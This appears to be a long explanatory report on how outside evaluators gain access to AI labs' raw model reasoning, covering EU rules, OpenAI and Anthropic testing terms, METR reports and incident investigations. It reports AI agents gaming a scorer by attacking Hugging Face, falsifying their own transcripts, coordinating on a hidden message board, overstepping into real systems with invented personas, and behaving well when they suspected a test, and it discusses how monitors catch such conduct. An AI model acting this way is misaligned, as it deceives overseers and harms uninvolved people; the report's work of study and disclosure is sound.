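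Scott and Jahangir also caution that neither the audits nor the companies' own risk assessments establish whether users are safe. Both measure companies against the risks and duties listed in the Act, and a company can follow every required procedure while its service still does harm. Companies' figures can also omit essential context. TikTok stated that it had labeled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether these were all the AI-generated videos on the platform. That number would be nearly all of them if there were 80 million, but only about a quarter if there were 300 million.

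### ChatGPT's designation

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, because it can search the web and the Act has no category for AI services. OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to meet the additional duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. These duties include annual audits and researcher access.

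A vetted researcher could therefore ask for ChatGPT's raw reasoning, for example to study how it chooses sources when users ask about an election. OpenAI would almost certainly invoke the trade-secret clause, and the coordinator would have to decide whether an enclave protected the company's secrets well enough. The request would also test whether raw reasoning counts as data under Article 40.

Even a successful request would leave many safety questions unanswered. The designation covers a public service, so researchers would have difficulty using it to obtain transcripts from unreleased OpenAI models. The conditions also favor academics over the specialists who already test AI models, because an evaluator that sells its services to AI labs might struggle to show that it is independent of commercial interests.

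## Raw reasoning sent to outside evaluators over an API

Article 40 may exclude evaluators that sell their services to AI labs, but several specialist evaluators already receive raw reasoning by private agreement. The lab gives the evaluator a special API key, a secret code that identifies the sender of each request. The evaluator then runs tests from its own computers, while the model stays on the lab's servers. Requests made with this key return the full reasoning instead of the summary or empty field that an ordinary key returns, and the evaluator can store the reasoning with the rest of the transcript.

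The evaluator starts every run itself, so it can notice when a transcript is missing. The academics who studied Facebook's web links could not easily spot missing data. The evaluator learns much less from its tests about how the lab's own staff use the model. It may also build up an archive that it has to protect from theft.

### Testing without the reasoning

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, launched in 2023. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many evaluators once treated a model as a chatbot, asking it a question and judging its answer. Labs had little hidden reasoning to share until OpenAI released o1 in September 2024.

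METR and Apollo Research have used the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models in their evaluations since GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Before that, they apparently spent most of a year testing reasoning models without it. METR also had to submit some of its reports to companies for approval.

Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 shows what evaluators had been missing without raw reasoning. Apollo led the model to understand that high scores might block its release or trigger unlearning, which is training that removes an ability. This gave a model that wanted to avoid those outcomes a reason to answer badly, but GPT-5.5 scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third. In 52% of the samples, though, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the control condition. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it thought someone was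 checking, so its scores are less reassuring than they would look to an evaluator who saw only the answers.

### OpenAI's testing terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) states that several organizations received direct access to GPT-5's reasoning so that they could look for deception that might not show up anywhere else. Some also tested versions with fewer safeguards. Where necessary, OpenAI agreed not to retain data from the tests. It attached security controls to this access but did not describe them.

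By default, OpenAI gives testers the model it intends to release. It provides deeper access, including to the raw reasoning, only when it decides that an evaluation needs it. If an EU coordinator turns down a researcher, the researcher receives reasons and can ask for a review, but OpenAI's account includes no equivalent for testers.

OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, either directly or with credits for using its models, and some decline. Payment never depends on the result, but a tester may still hope for another contract, as an auditor under the Digital Services Act may.

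The publication terms restrict testers more. Testers sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, checking for confidential information and factual errors. In the contract excerpts OpenAI released, a tester may publish noncommercial research only with its written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model still unreleased on the proposed publication date, and any work based on those outputs.

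Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model plans to deceive its users. If OpenAI releases the model, the tester can then seek approval to publish the finding as research on a public model. If OpenAI cancels the release but its staff keep using the model, the finding remains confidential. In one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, but those covering trade secrets do not, and OpenAI could argue that raw reasoning is a trade secret.

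OpenAI has approved substantial reports under such terms, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1. The public would probably not learn of a refusal, since the contract makes both the tester's work and the contract's terms confidential. It is therefore hard to tell how much OpenAI's power to approve reports has affected what testers publish.

Under OpenAI's later principles, a lab would have time to fix problems before an assessor published them and could request redactions, as Constantin (2026) reported that September in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI also wants assessors to "reach their own conclusions" about its safeguards. If the contracts changed too, labs would have much less control over what assessors publish, because they could request redactions but not approve the whole report.

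### Four companies and one public report

METR obtained better publication terms for a project with four competing companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. The report covers February 16 to March 16.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning. The company also answered questions about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how its staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve.

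This procedure lets a company protect its secrets without controlling the evaluator's conclusions. For example, a company could stop METR from revealing how many agents the company ran, but not from concluding that those agents posed a risk.

METR examined whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

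Raw reasoning helped METR most clearly in judging whether a company could catch a misbehaving agent. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. METR tested models on four benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning, and ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be. It also concluded, from information it received about the models' architecture, that none of the companies' best models could complete long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

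METR could not have supported this conclusion from the text alone. A model can write clear reasoning while doing its real planning elsewhere, and METR needed confidential technical information to rule that out for long chains of thought. It also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally exposed reasoning to graders, so a company could make such a statement sincerely and still have damaged the reasoning. An evaluator with only API access cannot check whether this has happened.

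METR says the depth of access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Because the assessment covers a company's internal use of AI over a set period, METR can repeat it without waiting for a product launch.

### Silent exits and undisclosed redactions

The companies had no veto over the report, but each could withdraw from the pilot for any reason until it approved the release of its non-public information. If one withdrew, METR would not disclose that it had taken part. Readers therefore could not tell from the list of four companies whether a fifth had joined, disliked its private report and left, though nothing suggests that this happened.

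The option to leave also gives a company bargaining power while it stays. METR would lose months of work and some of its evidence if one of the four companies withdrew, so it has a reason to give way on disputed details. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the project. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

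Companies could remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgment. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions. This helps readers who trust METR's judgment, but it doesn't show how much material is missing. Some of the missing material was colorful detail that supported the main claims.

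METR also dropped some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. An honest evaluator might drop a weak claim anyway. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss, because a regulator or a large customer would want to know whether one company's agents were much less safe than another's.

The arrangement gave METR considerable freedom to publish, but no right to return for another assessment. METR sent the companies a draft of the report a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made small changes in response to their comments. It stands by its conclusions, though it says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

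### Theft and misfiled data at METR

An evaluator that works with four competing labs is an attractive target for thieves. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents and explained how it classifies the data it holds.

| Class | Data | API keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | transcripts and results that METR has made public | none |
| 2. Generic model access | unpublished results and transcripts from public models | keys for public models |
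| 3. Sensitive model access | results and outputs from private models, or containing hidden reasoning | keys for hidden reasoning, private models or models without the usual safeguards |
| 4. Highly sensitive information | companies' model designs, training processes, release dates and internal incidents | none |

METR puts hidden reasoning in class 3 even when the model is public. It uses information barriers to keep class 3 and 4 data from staff who don't need it. The boundary between the two classes may be less clear in practice, since a model's reasoning can contain clues about how its developer trained it.

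The first incident began in March 2026 with a researcher who had no access to classes 3 or 4. The researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a Google login. A flaw in the AI-written app silently disabled the login and left the server open for several days. An attacker found the server and prompted an agent to reveal its API key. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in credits, which the models' developer had given METR for free.

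METR missed the theft because heavy use looked normal. Its evaluations consume huge numbers of tokens and often produce strange errors, so the stolen use was hard to tell from its own. Labs have similar trouble telling safety tests from distillation campaigns. Nobody was monitoring a bill either, and METR could not set a spending limit on this kind of key.

The stolen key worked only for public models and did not return hidden reasoning. A class 3 key could have done far more damage, because the thief would have received the raw reasoning with every response, without needing a trick to extract it. If a response cost 20 cents, $600,000 would buy 3 million of them, nearly as many as the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot AI in February 2026. A lab can greatly reduce this risk by capping the number of requests each evaluator's key allows.

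The second incident involved class 3 data. In early May someone warned METR that hackers, apparently after money and perhaps access to frontier models, were targeting it. The attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing their passwords. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database query tool through its public transcript viewer. The tool was supposed to search only public data, but a bug also gave access to unpublished results. Those should all have been class 2, but METR had put some class 3 data in the same database by mistake.

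An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it, and METR took the tool offline and paid a reward. The attackers had probed the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any non-public data. To read such data, they would have had to find the bug, exploit it, and identify and download the right transcripts without triggering an error message, which METR considers highly unlikely. METR investigated both incidents with a security firm, Calif, but did not publish the logs, so outsiders cannot check its findings. It also did not say whether the misplaced data included hidden reasoning.

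METR's barriers worked in the first incident, but a filing mistake bypassed them in the second. The US Census Bureau's researchers could hardly make that mistake, because they never hold the files. METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems, hired a security lead and made its access credentials expire sooner. It also requires a security review before researchers put an app online, and it monitors keys for unusual use.

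*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reported the best-documented leak of raw reasoning in 2026, which came through the labs' own customer interfaces. METR's incidents justify stricter storage rules for evaluators, but they are a much weaker reason to refuse to share any reasoning.

### Tests that reached real systems

Evaluators can also cause harm while running a test. During tests run by two of OpenAI's outside partners in the summer of 2026, models attacked systems belonging to people who weren't involved.

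One partner was Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities for the labs. It had built a simulated company for models to break into. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the simulated company's name unintentionally matched a real internet domain, and that the test environment had internet access by mistake. In a few runs, models attacked the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models exploited the site and then found and used login details for it.

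The same flaw affected several of Irregular's customers. Irregular says the first public disclosure came on July 30, when Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfigured third-party test environment.

Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Its staff typically have two or three days to run thousands of simulations before a model's release, and the logs are full of attacks that the tests require. Irregular found no evidence that any customer's data had leaked. It waited to publish its account until the affected customers had commented, which was courteous but gave them some control over the timing.

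The other partner was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure their full abilities. In 10 of the runs, the models took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the real internet.

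Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions, though it says that several of them nearly succeeded.

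AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and contained the behavior within about an hour. AISI had no system designed to watch the tests as they ran. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and plans an independent review by METR. In October it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

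Neither partner is known to have leaked raw reasoning. The danger came from giving capable agents internet access, which AISI did deliberately, and from testing them with reduced safeguards. An evaluator can use a sealed environment with no internet connection to study whether a model recognizes a test or hides its abilities. A lab that cited these incidents as a reason to withhold reasoning from that kind of evaluator would be gatekeeping.

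OpenAI announced on August 4 that it would review outside testing, including how it identifies high-risk tests and decides on requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, the handling of login credentials, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test, and how quickly partners must report an incident. These are sensible subjects for stricter rules, but the announcement did not set any. Irregular proposed that labs and evaluators agree in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident. Without an agreement, they would have to negotiate over confidential records during an emergency.

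Some evaluators now also work on site at the labs, which can then keep the transcripts on their own systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of such work at OpenAI. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations would use a secure on-site environment.

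## Six days of reading transcripts inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, in computer environments that it had meant to isolate from each other. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn how ExploitGym scored their work so that they could fool the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model drove most of the activity. OpenAI noticed suspicious behavior on July 19, after the attack was over, and disclosed its role two days later.

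OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. Their investigators read raw reasoning on OpenAI's premises, and the company could remove material from what they published.

### The agreed questions

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR read the transcripts with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They had planned one two-day visit, starting on the evening of July 29. OpenAI invited them back for two more days on August 5 and again on August 15.

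The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them or only testing them?
- What instructions did the agents receive?
- What were their key actions, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the design of ExploitGym contribute to their behavior?

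OpenAI requested the last question. The other six resemble questions that METR had proposed for such investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had also wanted investigators to ask how an agent's motives arose from its training, but the agreement excluded this question. It also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

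The inquiry also covered only a short period, officially June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. OpenAI states in its technical report that agents had built an earlier message board in May, and that the agents behind the July board had been in training while the May board existed. The investigators saw one transcript from that earlier period. The inquiry also did not cover an incident after July 13, in which agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

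The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This ruled out experiments like the one in which Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning. The investigators could read an agent's stated reasons for joining the attack, but they could not change one of those reasons and see whether the agent still joined.

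METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit Wijk and colleagues value at about $400,000. OpenAI also raised METR's limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the investigators asked for a broader selection. It had found these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. A search like this could easily miss agents that helped in less obvious ways.

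The investigators could test the selection because OpenAI had also given them a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators traced only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test on around 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

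Before the second visit, the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data. OpenAI replied that reconstructing it would take substantial extra time. The investigators agreed to continue with what they had, as long as their report described the gaps. In their next draft, they warned that they had seen only a minority of the activity and could be missing important events. OpenAI then collected a fuller set and invited them back. The freedom to describe the gaps in public probably gave the investigators more leverage than anything else in the agreement.

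For the new set, OpenAI selected the two models' ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 that contained the message board's address. These 1,196 transcripts brought the total to about 1,300, after allowing for overlap. The investigators then repeated their test with 100 new messages. They found the exact action that wrote each of 93 messages, identified the likely author of six more, and could not trace the remaining one.

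The investigators concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. The sample supports this, because if the true figure were 95%, a random sample of 100 messages would contain at most one untraceable message only about 4% of the time. But the test could not detect agents that had read the board without posting, or messages sent by other routes. Many transcripts also had missing sections, so the investigators estimated that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

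Fabio Giglietto had exposed the gap in Facebook's dataset through a similar comparison, but he used publicly available figures, whereas OpenAI supplied both records that the investigators compared. The agents had also gained control of the system that held the message board before OpenAI copied the board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

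The investigators had taken "PHASEONE" to be a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned from the fuller data that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated the work of hundreds of others. They also discovered that some of their transcripts contained false entries.

### False entries in unredacted transcripts

At least 96 transcripts, or just over 7%, contained entries the agents had falsified. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved each exercise in the permitted way, so they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the transcript showed an agent telling the computer to print "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST".

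OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. But the attestation did not cover corruption by the agents, which had altered some entries as the system recorded them. A tamper-evident log would have preserved these false entries, because it reveals only changes made after recording.

The falsified entries the investigators found were all small, obvious tests. More skillful ones would have been harder to detect, and the automated search missed some cases, including one by the agent that founded the message board. The investigators argued that if agents had progressed from crude tests to undetectable forgery, some intermediate attempts should have been visible. This is a good reason to think large-scale forgery is unlikely, but it doesn't rule it out.

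Raw reasoning was especially useful because the agents don't seem to have falsified it. After the "SPOOFTEST" result, the agent noted in its reasoning that the real output had not appeared. Someone reading only the actions might have mistaken the result for a glitch. A search for agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer found none. The investigators suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about graders reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, training on reasoning could deprive investigators of their best way to notice a false record.

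### The limit of thirty raw passages

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others in curly braces, with angle brackets around any part they were unsure about.

Readers can check one of these paraphrases against OpenAI's post, which quotes what appears to be the same passage in raw form. An agent considers searching a program's history for bugs that might help another agent, and notes that its own task would not benefit. The original continues, "Yet collective may yield generic route if someone frees time." In the paraphrase, the agent reasons that its help "might free other agents' time" and that they could then find a generally useful approach.

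The paraphrase keeps the main point, that the agent is thinking of helping others with no benefit to itself. It drops the word "collective", which suggests that the agent saw the others as a group with shared aims. It also makes the last sentence clearer than it was. In the original, someone has to free up time before the collective can find a general method, and the agent doesn't say who. In the paraphrase, the agent's own help frees up the time. The agent may have meant this, but a reader of the paraphrase would not know there was any doubt.

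Elsewhere, the investigators discuss the agents' talk of a "collective", so the paraphrase does not hide it. Losing the original wording would matter more to another researcher who wanted to count such words or work out what they meant, as OpenAI did with o3's "watchers". The report also seems to paraphrase another passage twice, once with "periodic check" and once with "automated check", and readers cannot tell which is closer to the original.

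The limit also removed some evidence. One agent had developed a much more powerful way to falsify its transcript, and then seemed unsure whether this would fool the scorer. The investigators did not include the passage among the thirty they quoted, and they left it out entirely because they weren't confident enough of its meaning to paraphrase it. A limit on quotation therefore affects ambiguous passages most, and readers most need the exact words of those passages.

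A limit on the number of passages is also poorly matched to the risk. A hundred short passages would be far too few for distillation. A single passage might reveal something about how OpenAI trained the model, but checking each passage would protect against that better than counting them. A fixed number does save the two sides from arguing over every quotation. OpenAI did not apply the investigators' limit of thirty passages to itself. Its post, published the same day, contains more than a dozen raw passages that it chose.

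### Redactions and revisions

OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model, and some numbers, such as details of the transcripts' length, the agents' remaining budgets, and how often their computer environments reset.

Like METR's earlier report on four companies, this one opens with a statement that nothing important to the conclusions was removed, except where noted. That statement doesn't cover the gaps the report marks. The investigators say the missing details about resets did not matter for understanding the incident, but they don't say the same about the missing context on the research model. Someone judging whether the same behavior could appear in a released model would want that context.

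OpenAI responded to drafts of the report four times between August 2 and August 24. Besides redactions, it gave feedback that led the investigators to correct the report and change its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. This went well beyond the Census Bureau's output review. Some of the feedback must have made the report more accurate, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems best. But readers cannot tell those corrections from changes that only made the report more favorable to OpenAI.

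Keeping the transcripts at OpenAI caused errors of a different kind. After each visit, the investigators worked on the report elsewhere and could not go back to the evidence. For example, they describe an agent that came under pressure to sacrifice its own task for an experiment, but they could not confirm that the agent did so. A secure enclave would serve investigators better if they could return to it while revising their report.

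### An OpenAI model as the reader

Semafor estimates that the transcripts contained about as much text as 10,000 novels. The three investigators had six days, but reading all of it would have taken them more than nine years at a rate of one novel a day each.

The investigators therefore had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI first had to switch off filters that interfered with Sol's analysis of the hacking. Sol then searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behavior, such as attempts to deceive people, and rated each example from 1 to 5. Other agents followed up on the results and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators themselves read many messages and excerpts from many transcripts, but they had to accept much of the agents' analysis without checking it.

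Some of the mistakes were ordinary. One agent left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also found a more troubling bias in Sol, which often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the code look harmless. The agent analyzing the transcript did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it said the first account may have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission. Neither analysis agent plainly lied, but the investigators said they could not rule out deliberate deception by Sol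 and might not have noticed it.

This bias affects some findings more than others. The investigators could read quoted passages themselves, and the number of messages on the board did not depend much on Sol's bias. But Sol also reported that agents very rarely considered how to avoid detection by humans, which is what a reader inclined to excuse them would have reported. OpenAI's researchers had a similar impression, and their own monitoring had found nothing notable by then. This gives the finding some support, but the support comes from the company under investigation.

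A model from another developer might have been less biased toward OpenAI's agents, but using one would normally have meant sending OpenAI's raw reasoning to a competitor. OpenAI could avoid that by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Such a model would probably be less capable, but investigators could use it to recheck the findings that depended most on Sol's judgment.

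The investigators believed that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but that they could not have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. *How good are slop vestigators* reports that Greenblatt has called the investigation a "slop-vestigation", and introduces a test of AI models on this kind of work. The test gives models the logs from a different message board used by OpenAI agents and measures how well they reproduce a published investigation of that board. Future investigators could use such a test to choose a model before they arrive.

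### The dispute over independence

Critics argue that this was not an independent investigation. OpenAI set the dates, selected the evidence and could cut the report. It could also decline to invite METR back after the next incident, or stop giving METR free use of OpenAI's models. The critics say OpenAI took credit for openness without accepting the scrutiny that other industries would expect. Some want the law to make labs admit investigators after serious incidents, and want those investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

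The redaction terms support much of this criticism. The agreement guaranteed only that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general. It allowed OpenAI to remove anything else from the 91-page report that was not already public, including nearly everything the investigators had learned.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge some of this pressure. They repeat METR's earlier point that it needs good relationships with AI companies, and add that they worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. These concerns affected their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. METR says donations fund its work and that it discloses any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes METR as saying the arrangement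 "sets an excellent precedent".

OpenAI calls the investigation independent. It said that it limited quotations and left out numbers to protect its intellectual property, and that it initially refused to provide broader data because reconstructing the data would take time. It assembled a much fuller set within two weeks, which makes the second explanation more believable. The intellectual property explanation is harder for outsiders to assess, because OpenAI had to justify its redactions only to the people whose report it was cutting.

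The investigators did differ from OpenAI on one conclusion. OpenAI describes agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. The investigators found that by the time of the attack, the agents already knew how to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn about the scorer. When Sol classified 100 agents that had joined the attack at its busiest hour, about 60% were mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30% solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI also discusses the agents' efforts to fool the scorer, so the difference is partly one of emphasis, but it suggests that OpenAI did not dictate the findings.

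OpenAI had more control than the investigators over how the two reports would fit together, because it read several drafts of theirs before both came out on August 26. It says their work informed its own analysis. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims. Those claims include its explanation of how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI says unauthorized communication between agents had become more common during a run that contributed to the research model.

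## Employee-level access for METR at Anthropic

The investigators at OpenAI read transcripts the company had gathered for them and could not return to the evidence between visits. METR's staff have worked inside Anthropic for much longer, with access more like that of its employees. The AI industry calls this embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to employees.

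METR already knew Anthropic fairly well. METR's *Updates* lists three reviews of the company's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026. In March 2026, METR also published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Access like a risk team's

Anthropic announced the new arrangement on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Instead, it would show the information to evaluators and have them share their evidence and conclusions about the risks.

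Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that they can use the company's internal tools much as its own risk assessment staff do. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 adds in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues who work on risk.

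These accounts of the terms mention tools and systems but not raw reasoning. A risk team would probably need raw reasoning to judge how a model behaves, so METR's staff can presumably read it too. An explicit promise of this access would be safer, because a company that grants an auditor access "like" a team's can change that access by changing what the team sees.

This access could make it much easier to check that records are complete. The investigators at OpenAI had to rely on the company's own searches, which at first found only about 30% of the relevant activity. An evaluator with a risk team's tools may be able to run the search herself. Colleagues who talk freely could also help with a problem Michael Wagner noticed at Meta, where researchers seldom volunteered information. How much this helps depends on whether Anthropic's staff treat the evaluators as colleagues.

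METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in each category. It could, for instance, stretch a category for training information to cover any passage of raw reasoning in which a model speculates about how a grader will score it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a regulator would settle disputes over what belongs in a category.

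Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The two roles are more alike in their daily work than in their powers. A bank examiner reports to a public body that can order the bank to change course, so it matters less if the public never sees the evidence. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything and has influence mostly through what it publishes, so redactions weaken it more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner.

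### Rival labs and paid evaluators

Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with negotiations over such terms, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had soon agreed.

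These people said the labs worried mainly that embedded staff could take secrets to a rival. One person described two remedies under discussion. Lab employees might observe the evaluators as they work, and evaluators embedded at one lab might have to stay away from the others while they are there.

An observer would make theft harder, but would also hear what the lab's employees say to the evaluators. An engineer who thinks colleagues rushed a safety test is more likely to say so in private. The rule against working at two labs at once would prevent projects like METR's report on four companies if it applied to whole organizations. Applying it to individuals would do less harm, though a small organization might struggle to find enough people. The rule would also do little to stop information from spreading, since an evaluator who moves to another lab a month later still knows what she learned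 at the first.

METR has its own rules against this kind of leak. In February, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, including which company is developing it, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules protect one lab's secrets from METR's other staff, but they depend on METR to enforce them.

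Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their employees and relies on individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. In August 2026 METR reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, so it could probably keep paying salaries if it lost any one lab's goodwill. It is less independent operationally, because it does this work in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment and with free use of Anthropic's models, none of which its donors can replace.

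The consulting firm Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, does not meet the financial standard. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture to embed evaluators, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture's work will include testing models and their safeguards, and it will have the same incentive PwC had at Facebook to keep a large client happy. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. It aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support them.

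### Eleven weeks on the speed of research

On November 5, METR published its first major result from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examines how much AI models have sped up the company's research. If models help build better models, which then help build still better ones, a lab could advance faster than outsiders or its own safety staff can follow.

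METR's work began on August 12, two months before Anthropic announced its new terms, and ended on October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. That staffing amounts to almost 140 working days, compared with 18 for the three people who spent six days at OpenAI. METR also reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used in training, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment and used most of its free tokens to analyze data.

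Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, even though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive permission to try those models itself. The assessment is therefore a much better test of what METR could publish than of access to raw reasoning.

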